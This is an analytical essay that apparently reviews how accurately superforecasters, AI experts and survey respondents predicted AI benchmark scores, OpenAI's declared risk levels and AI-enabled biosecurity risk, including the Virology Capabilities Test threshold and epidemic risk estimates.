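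In 2023 Steinhardt compared the tournament's final forecasts with those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The 2024 results were not yet available, so he used the newer Metaculus forecasts in their place.

| Test | Chance of exceeding superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding AI experts' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

If the tournament forecasts had been well calibrated, these figures would have been around 5%. Both groups were therefore probably too sure that scores would stay low, especially the superforecasters. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind's superforecasters. He was judging his own forecasts, although he had published them in advance. His results also cover two of the same tests as FRI's, so they add less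 than results on new questions would.

A similar Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), closed with a best score of 94.8%. The AI experts' final 95th percentile for 2024 was 95%, so even their forecast would only just have covered that result. FRI's figure of 21.4% suggests that the tournament's own question closed at a lower score.

People can disagree about which results count even when the test is fixed. In August 2023, after Steinhardt's cut-off for that year, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it write and run code, almost 15 percentage points above the 69.6% record under his rules. A reader asked whether the higher score should count. Another commenter replied that the question's rules excluded calculators, because a short script can try a thousand possible answers until one works.

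### Why participants expected slower progress

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar collected the arguments about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it might be. Advanced AI meant a single system that could do four things, including passing a two-hour test against judges who were trying to expose it as a machine. The median forecast for its arrival was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The arguments were mostly about systems much more capable than those that did well on MATH, so they explain the participants' general outlook better than any particular test-score forecast.

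Many participants distrusted predictions of fast progress because earlier ones had failed. One team noted that people had made many over-optimistic predictions in the roughly 75 years since the idea of AI arose. Others mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose bold claims about AGI had not come true. These failures are a good reason to doubt someone who says human-level AI is ten years away, but a much weaker reason to doubt fast progress on next year's test scores, where recent forecasts had been too low. One participant cited Steinhardt's first results and called them "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

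Some forecasters expected progress to flatten out. One team pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so nobody can tell from the curve when the slowdown will start. But this gives no reason to expect the slowdown within two years. The same team cited driverless cars as a technology where the last 10% of the problem takes most of the work.

Participants also doubted that companies could keep putting more money and computing power into training. One team calculated that the trend up to 2018 would lead to training costs of $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' total budgets. The team was right that this trend could not continue. But superforecasters expected very slow growth, as *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows by comparing their forecasts with estimates from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks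 AI trends.

| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts of all kinds | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

Two years of growth at 11% would multiply spending by 1.23, compared with 1.8 at Epoch's lower rate and 3.7 at its higher rate. Epoch's numbers are estimates and do not prove the others wrong, but compared with them, superforecasters were assuming a sharp slowdown in both spending and algorithms, which would make high test scores by 2024 look unlikely.

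One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", because more computing power and data could be enough to overcome many of the obstacles they had in mind.

### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The experts' advantage on AI disappears in the full set of questions, which also covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

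Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their AI errors did not come from general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

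In both climate examples, superforecasters were more accurate because they expected less change, but the same caution made them less accurate on AI. This may help explain why the groups were about equally accurate overall, although two climate results and four AI results are too few to be sure. If this explanation is right, the groups' similar average accuracy is little help in deciding which to ask about AI.

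Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The result is poor support for assuming no change in AI. That rule would have predicted that the record on the MATH benchmark would stay at about 50%, so its good average must have come from other subjects.

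Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the two groups. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors balance. On the four AI questions, most people guessed too low, so taking the median could not correct the error.

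### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly thought AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by 2100, for example, that would have been some reason to agree with them.

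Good judgement may still help with long-run questions. Two people who disagree about 2100 may make the same forecasts for 2024, in which case the 2024 results will not show which of them is right. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern: people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Participants' accuracy on 38 questions also depended partly on luck, so a modest connection between that accuracy and their long-run forecasts would have been hard to detect.

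The long-run forecasts were also unstable. In a survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a median 15% chance that, by 2070, world output in some year would be more than 15% above its previous peak, but only a 5% chance that this would happen by 2100. These answers contradict each other, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Participants may have been careless because FRI did not reward accuracy in this survey and they did not discuss their answers.

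A laboratory therefore cannot decide whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe by checking who predicted test scores more accurately. A forecaster's record on similar AI questions is much more relevant to predicting capability thresholds that a model may cross in the next year or two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, in which organisers track the accuracy of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. Until such a record exists, it makes sense to ask both superforecasters and AI experts, and to give the experts somewhat more weight on questions about test scores.

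The best-informed people may be unable to take part. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one tournament participant wrote that he had recused himself from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A laboratory that runs its own panel can share such results with its forecasters, but an outside organiser usually doesn't have them.

One of the tournament questions that close in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, it will show almost nothing about which group forecast better, because they gave that outcome similar probabilities of 99% and 91%.

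## The AI 2025 survey and OpenAI's declared risk levels

At the end of 2024, 421 people filled in an online survey about how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Four of the eleven questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it had given its models. The 2022 tournament had no questions of this kind.

AI Digest, which makes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose researchers include an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. People were arguing at the time over whether AI progress was stalling, and the survey let them record their expectations before the results came in. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). All questions were optional, so the number of answers varied between questions.

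### Who took part

Anyone could take part in the survey, which the organisers advertised on X, in their newsletter and through their own networks. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with them, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years' experience. A few respondents were well-known forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third on the final leaderboard, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

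Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% thought so by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, under a different definition. The survey gives the views of a young, worried and self-selected group, so its results can't be used to judge superforecasters' accuracy.

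### OpenAI's levels when the survey opened

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and model autonomy, which included abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The survey questions used "pre-mitigation" ratings, meaning the risk level before OpenAI added safeguards, and took the reasoning model o1-preview as the starting point.

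The organisers' pages give different risk levels for o1-preview. In their May 2025 update, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. But OpenAI's scorecard, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, lists Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI confirmed the biology rating when it released the full o1 model, which it rated Medium, "same as o1-preview".

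If cybersecurity had already been at Medium, a question about whether it would reach Medium would have been settled before the survey opened. The survey questions are consistent with OpenAI's scorecard, so the mistake was probably only in the later update and did not mislead respondents.

OpenAI's ratings had also changed recently. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated that model borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critical post, OpenAI raised its CBRN rating to Medium with o1-preview because the model was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack. The post also notes that this result did not show whether the model could help a novice, which was the main difference between Medium and High.

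### The four forecasts

For each category, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a model at the next level or higher by 31 December 2025.

| Category | Rise in question | Median forecast | Organisers' final ruling | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| CBRN | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
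| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void | – |

The three scores average just under 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

OpenAI settled two of the questions early in 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* raised autonomy to Medium and left cybersecurity at Low. OpenAI then rated deep research Medium for cybersecurity, publishing the rating on 25 February, 36 days after the survey closed. Respondents had given a 60% chance to such a rise within the year, and it came in under two months. Because the survey had a single cut-off date, respondents who expected the rise in February scored no better than those who expected it in November.

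A forecaster who leaned heavily on the status quo, giving each rise in risk level a 10% chance, would have done much worse, scoring 0.81 on every question that ended in a yes. The median respondent did expect change in the two categories that depend most on coding and computer use, areas where they also expected test scores to rise.

### How the biology question became a yes

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that all four questions relied on. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new version, rated neither model High in any of the three remaining fields, one of which was biology and chemistry. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI no longer rated nuclear and radiological threats and committed only to researching them. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework.

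On 8 May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to rule the CBRN and persuasion questions "AMBIGUOUS", so neither would count. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It did the same for its next main model, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. In the final results, the CBRN question resolved yes and the persuasion question remained void.

There is a good case for the change. Under the 2023 definition, a model reached High if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a CBRN threat. A single kind of threat was enough, so a model that was High in biology would have been High in CBRN. Removing nuclear and radiological threats could only make a High rating harder to reach. The 2025 wording about novices is also close to the older wording about basic training, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released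 later that year, met the older standard.

The case against counting the July and August ratings is that respondents were asked what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI never reported a High score for CBRN, a category it no longer had. The ratings were also precautions. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that OpenAI could not rule out that the two models could help someone make a biological weapon.

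Resolving the question as yes seems better if the aim is to find out whether respondents saw the change coming. But the organisers made that decision after they knew what OpenAI had done, which can bias the scores. If they would have voided the question had OpenAI declared nothing, the question could only ever count as a yes, and people who gave high probabilities could only gain from it.

Metaculus carried copies of the same questions, but very few people answered them. On *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), which opened on 4 December, nine forecasters put the chance of a High CBRN rating at 40%. The forecast later fell to 10%, perhaps partly because forecasters doubted that a rating under the new framework would count. The cybersecurity copy had eight forecasters and resolved yes, like the original.

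### How much depends on the ruling

The table below gives the median forecasts' average score under four ways of settling the two disputed questions.

| CBRN | Persuasion | Questions scored | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Void | 3 | 0.26 |
| Void | Void | 2 | 0.14 |
| No | No | 4 | 0.13 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 0.23 |

Each row scores the same forecasts against a different resolution of the questions. The top row uses the organisers' final ruling, and the second uses the ruling they expected in May. The third uses a literal reading of the questions, given that OpenAI reported no High score in either category. The respondents did well on the literal reading but slightly worse than a coin flip under the final ruling.

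Even without the dispute, three or four questions about one company would be too few and too closely linked to measure forecasting skill. It was also partly luck that any of them had a clear answer. If OpenAI had replaced its framework in January, before it published the new cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, the answers to all four would have been in doubt, because the new version has no Medium level.

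The ruling would have mattered less to a laboratory deciding when to prepare. The 30% forecast for CBRN scored poorly, but it was well above the 10% at which the hypothetical laboratory in the cost-loss example starts preparing.

### Why respondents doubted that biology would reach High

Some respondents thought OpenAI would have a reason to under-report, since a High rating would bring public scrutiny. A forecaster could therefore believe a model would be capable enough for a High rating and still expect OpenAI not to declare one.

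Epoch AI considers this only a small part of the explanation, because OpenAI would have had the same incentive in every category. But the incentive was stronger in some categories than in others. OpenAI could release a Medium model without further safeguards, so raising cybersecurity or autonomy from Low to Medium had little effect on its plans, whereas raising biology or persuasion from Medium to High could delay a product. Respondents gave 60% and 65% to the changes from Low to Medium, and 30% and 40% to the changes from Medium to High. Many of them may have had this difference in mind, or they may simply have thought High was a harder level to reach. The medians are consistent with both explanations.

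OpenAI over-reported the risk level of ChatGPT agent. The survey had closed before OpenAI publicly warned that a High model was coming, so respondents could not take the warnings into account.

Epoch AI puts more weight on a mistake respondents made about biology. Under the 2023 definition, a model reached High if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create any CBRN threat. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the second criterion did not require novelty, and these respondents did not expect models to help beginners that much. It is still unclear whether the models could give beginners that much help.

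### The benchmark questions

Five other questions were about the best score any AI system would reach on a fixed test by the end of 2025. RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong reference solution. The other four report the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 professional capture-the-flag tasks, OSWorld has several hundred everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

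| Test | Best score respondents were shown | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

These forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament, though they covered only one year instead of two or three. The crowd also leaned towards fast progress in a year when progress was fast, so the result might be weak evidence of how well it would do in a slow one.

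Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores, but they were about as accurate as everyone else. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Cotra explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the forecasts she recorded on 13 December 2024 overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath.

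More than a third of respondents to each of these five questions also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five tests, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, close to the ideal 80%, although the figure for Cybench alone was only 70%.

The largest error was on Cybench, and the organisers caused part of it. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also expected developers to withhold high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, and others argued that the test was hard but did not look at the trend in scores.

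The 82% comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks. The company had not set up the remaining one of the 40 tasks, but including it would have changed the score only slightly, to 80% if the model failed it or 82.5% if it solved it.

Other results are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks either might have scored higher, in which case the near-perfect forecast would have been too low. Some respondents had forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest score that the survey's background material suggested was possible.

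Epoch AI first recorded a score of 66.3% for OSWorld and called the median forecast fairly close. It later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubled the error. In July 2025, after people had made their forecasts, OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks. About 10% of the tasks also use live data from the web. So a benchmark question can have the same problem as the CBRN question, where organisers score something different from what forecasters predicted.

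### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened, and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters on the leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after.

The survey's overall FrontierMath median of 40% came close to the final score of 40.7% because it combined forecasts that were far too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before o3 was around 30 points below the final score, or roughly 11%, which o3 had passed before the year began. The median after o3 was about 10 points too high, or roughly 51%. If the survey had closed on 19 December, FrontierMath would have been its least accurate forecast.

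Later respondents may have forecast too high partly because the figure they were given, 24%, was OpenAI's own measurement. The final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 19%.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. After the announcement, the organisers raised the best score shown to respondents from 55% to o3's 71.7%. They later said that this score did not count, because OpenAI had let the model make five attempts at each problem and kept the best. Under the survey's rules, the record at the end of December was 62%. Some respondents started from about 72%, which may explain part of the overshoot, although others still used 55%.

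### Revenue and public concern

The last two questions were about AI's effects on business and public opinion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because respondents again saw an outdated starting figure. It was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while the December total was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure doesn't explain the whole gap, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

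They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. They expected fast technical progress but had no consistent bias about its consequences, underestimating on one question and overestimating on the other.

### The 2026 survey

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. Its announcement covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI helps people do their work), but does not mention declared risk levels.

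The organisers wrote more explicit rules for measures that change. One question is about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks. A copy of the question is on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, as *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Under the rules there, if Epoch AI revises its method, the organisers will normally use the latest official scores. If the meaning of the scores has changed, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. This still leaves one person with a lot of discretion, but forecasters know about it in advance. Lifland also ruled on the 2025 questions, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

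Traders on Manifold considered 170 to 175 the most likely range, with a probability of 29%, and gave 165 to 170 a probability of 21%. Cotra forecast 169. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, but the question is still open because more than three months of the year remain.

Manifold's question *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* also depends on what OpenAI chooses to publish. The test is built around research and engineering bottlenecks, and OpenAI grades the submissions. Under Manifold's rules, the question becomes ambiguous if the company releases no results in 2026. Forecasters who expect OpenAI to withhold a high score therefore have no reason to lower their forecasts the way some did for Cybench a year earlier. But the question may never be answered, and that could be most likely when the score is alarming.

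OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings have kept rising since the first survey. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September. The 2025 survey covered only the step from Low to Medium, so we can't infer from its 60% figure whether the same crowd would have foreseen High or Critical.

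## Forecasts of when AI would match virologists on a troubleshooting test

FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast when AI language models might gain each of thirteen abilities in biology, and how much each ability would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. FRI released the study in July 2025 and summarised it in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

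Most of the experts held doctorates, and 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but few participants are likely to have followed AI test scores closely, since the experts' field was biology and the superforecasters were generalists.

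### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the thirteen abilities was a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a person or model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. SecureBio, which developed the test, explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that practical laboratory work depends on knowledge people pick up from colleagues and rarely write down. Exam-style questions about facts don't measure this knowledge.

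SecureBio had 68 virologists write more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio threw out any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. They cover methods that researchers routinely use but that could also help someone misuse a virus. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

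To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions that matched their stated specialities, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for each of them.

Specialists averaged 22.1%, which seems very low. This is partly because each correct answer is the solution a few virologists agreed on, and a competent virologist might have solved the problem differently. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contains many experts' views. SecureBio also found that models consistently disagreed with the answer key in a few cases, so some of its answers may be questionable.

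### Beating the best of five teams

FRI asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. This is a harder standard than beating the average virologist, because team members can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, and the best of five teams will usually score well above the average team.

After the survey, the researchers compared AI with human teams. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, they did this because experts had said that AI matching a top team would substantially raise the risk of an epidemic. Working with SecureBio, they found that o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025. The median participant had expected this after 2030.

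Participants had to predict both how well models would do and how well the best team of virologists would do. Someone who assumed that the team would get 80% of the questions right would have given a late date even with an accurate view of AI. The forecasts may therefore have been wrong partly because participants overestimated the virologists.

It is also not certain that o3 crossed the threshold, because the question was about outperforming the best team, and FRI says that o3 can "match" a group of top virologists. *Bio hazards*, a press article, gives newer models scores of 55% to 61% on what appears to be the same test and describes them as on a par with teams of top virologists. On a strict reading, models may have crossed the threshold somewhat later than April 2025, or may only have matched the best team. Either way, models were at that level years before most participants expected.

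A participant whose median date was after 2030 implicitly put the chance of a crossing by the end of 2030 below 50%. If the April 2025 result counts as a crossing, the Brier score for that forecast is worse than (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

### How close models were during the survey

SecureBio published its results in April 2025, after the survey had closed, but they include models that were available before it opened.

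| Model | Available | Score | Compared with virologists in their own specialities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | First model to beat the median |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By April 2025 | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| o3 | By April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th percentile |

When participants answered, a publicly available model already outperformed three-quarters of the individual virologists. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, so an early version of the model that reached the threshold existed for most of the survey period. The participants who gave dates after 2030 mostly misjudged what AI could already do rather than how fast it would improve.

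The lack of public scores on this test partly excuses the forecasters' error. TIME reports that participants also didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was testing models for this ability. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, later tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only questions had risen more than fourfold. A forecaster who had seen that trend would have had good reason to expect an early crossing.

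There were other clues, though, such as OpenAI's Medium biology rating for o1-preview. Many biologists may have missed these clues because they didn't use the models. SecureBio surveyed some of the virologists who had worked on its test. Almost all expected that a model as good as they were would make them much more productive, but all said they weren't using language models in their work at the time. These virologists were not FRI's participants, but they had similar backgrounds.

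A laboratory could easily have avoided this mistake by running current models on the test and showing participants the scores before they forecast. The people who most needed a warning had better information than the panel, and OpenAI published its own "on the cusp" warning just as the survey was ending.

### Why early reviews make forecasters look too slow

FRI concluded that experts were underestimating what language models could do. The test result supports this, but reviewing date forecasts early tends to make even unbiased forecasters look as though they underestimated progress.

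Suppose a panel gives 2031 as its median date for each of ten thresholds. Models cross five of them early, in 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, and five late, in 2032, 2033, 2034, 2036 and 2039. The panel was too slow as often as it was too fast. This is what reviewers would find if they looked only at the thresholds that models had crossed so far:

| Review at the end of | Thresholds crossed | Crossed earlier than forecast |
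|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| 2030 | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| 2034 | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| 2039 | 10 | 5 (50%) |

Any crossing before 2031 comes earlier than forecast, so until then the reviewers can only find forecasts that predicted too late a date. The later-than-forecast crossings that would balance them haven't happened yet.

FRI's review has this problem because most experts expected models to reach the thirteen abilities between 2030 and 2040, and FRI reported on the outcomes in July 2025. A forecast of 2035 could not have been shown to be too early by July 2025.

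Reviewers can correct for this by checking all thirteen scenarios, including those that models have not met, and comparing the number met with the probabilities participants gave for that date. The table below shows how surprising one or two early crossings would be if forecasters had given every scenario the same chance of being met by July 2025. The chances are invented, and the calculation assumes the scenarios are independent.

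| Chance given to each scenario | Expected number met | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.65 | 49% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 75% | 38% |

One or two early crossings shouldn't count against a forecaster who gave each scenario a 10% chance of being crossed early, but they should count against one who gave each only 1%, even though both could have given 2035 as their median date. The scenarios are also linked, since better models would help with most of them, so several early crossings together are less surprising than they appear from the table.

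The selection problem therefore weakens the general claim that experts underestimate the pace of AI progress in biology, because one confirmed result out of thirteen is not enough to establish it. Selection is a much weaker excuse for the VCT forecasts, because models were already so close to the threshold when participants answered. The test-score questions in FRI's 2022 tournament also avoided this kind of selection by having fixed closing dates, and most forecasters underestimated progress there too.

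### How many of the thirteen scenarios models have met

In July 2025, FRI counted one of the thirteen scenarios, the one based on the VCT, as met. It considered a second, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats, likely to have been met. The total for late 2026 could be higher because models have improved a great deal, but there is no established figure.

The count also depends on which abilities someone has measured. Running a new model on a set of questions takes little time, but two of the scenarios involve AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and testing those would take a large, slow laboratory trial. The trial that Parry and colleagues' panel forecast used a different, harmless virus, so it can't settle either scenario. The count will therefore include more of the scenarios that are easy to test, which may also be the ones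 where models improve fastest.

Even a test that is easy to run may change before anyone reviews the forecasts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a version of the VCT with 279 questions instead of 322. The experts' score on its text-only questions is 21.1%, close to the original baseline, so the change probably matters little. But a reviewer in 2030 would have to decide whether a score on the new version can still be used to resolve the question that participants saw.

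### How much the threshold would raise the risk

FRI also asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, and 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that AI had matched the best team on the VCT. According to FRI's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants were to assume the test result arrived in the first three months of 2026.

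FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but their median rose by much less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to the forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*. TIME's headline that AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely" reflects the experts' answers, whereas the superforecasters' median not quite doubled.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-parameter model to estimate what crossing a biology threshold would mean for risk. The model starts with the number of people of a given type, such as science graduates, and estimates what share of them could make a virus, how many would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

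| Forecaster | Assumed AI ability | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | Matches the best team on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| FRI's superforecasters | Matches the best team on the VCT | 0.38% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Enables 10% more science graduates to make influenza and helps plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same as Righetti | 0.1% | 0.6% |

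Righetti's estimates cover only attacks by individuals or very small groups, while FRI's cover human-caused epidemics more broadly. The estimates are not fully independent, because FRI helped run Righetti's survey. Still, all four medians rise, by factors of about two to seven.

An explicit model lets readers see which assumptions matter most. Righetti assumes that about 0.03 in every million science graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and that AI help would double that rate. If the true rate were ten times lower, so would be the risk from science graduates. There is very little evidence about the rate because such attacks have been so rare. The central estimate of the yearly risk with AI help is 1.0%, but it is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

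Two of FRI's median estimates are hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written troubleshooting test, even though the first scenario sounds much more dangerous. The gap may be noise, or participants may not have compared the scenarios. Using such figures to decide which of two thresholds deserves stricter safeguards would be unwise.

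### Safeguards

FRI then asked how much two kinds of safeguard combined would reduce the risk in the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%.

Under the scenario's first safeguard, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download one and strip out its protections, and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids from customers' genetic sequences to check who those customers are and whether their orders look dangerous. TIME noted in 2025 that no law required these checks.

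One measure restricts the advice and the other restricts the materials. No AI company could bring the risk down to 0.4% alone, because even one with excellent safeguards would still depend on competitors not releasing an equally capable open model and on governments passing the screening laws.

### Why nobody can score the risk forecasts

Models arguably met the condition for the 1.5% forecast by reaching the best team's level before the deadline in early 2026. In 2029, FRI could therefore compare that forecast with what happened in 2028, but the result would be very weak evidence of who was right.

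If there is no such epidemic in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will earn nearly perfect Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.000225, respectively. That outcome would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.01 (99.7% ÷ 98.5%). It would take around 91 such years in a row to favour the lower forecast by three to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but investigators would first have to establish that people had caused it.

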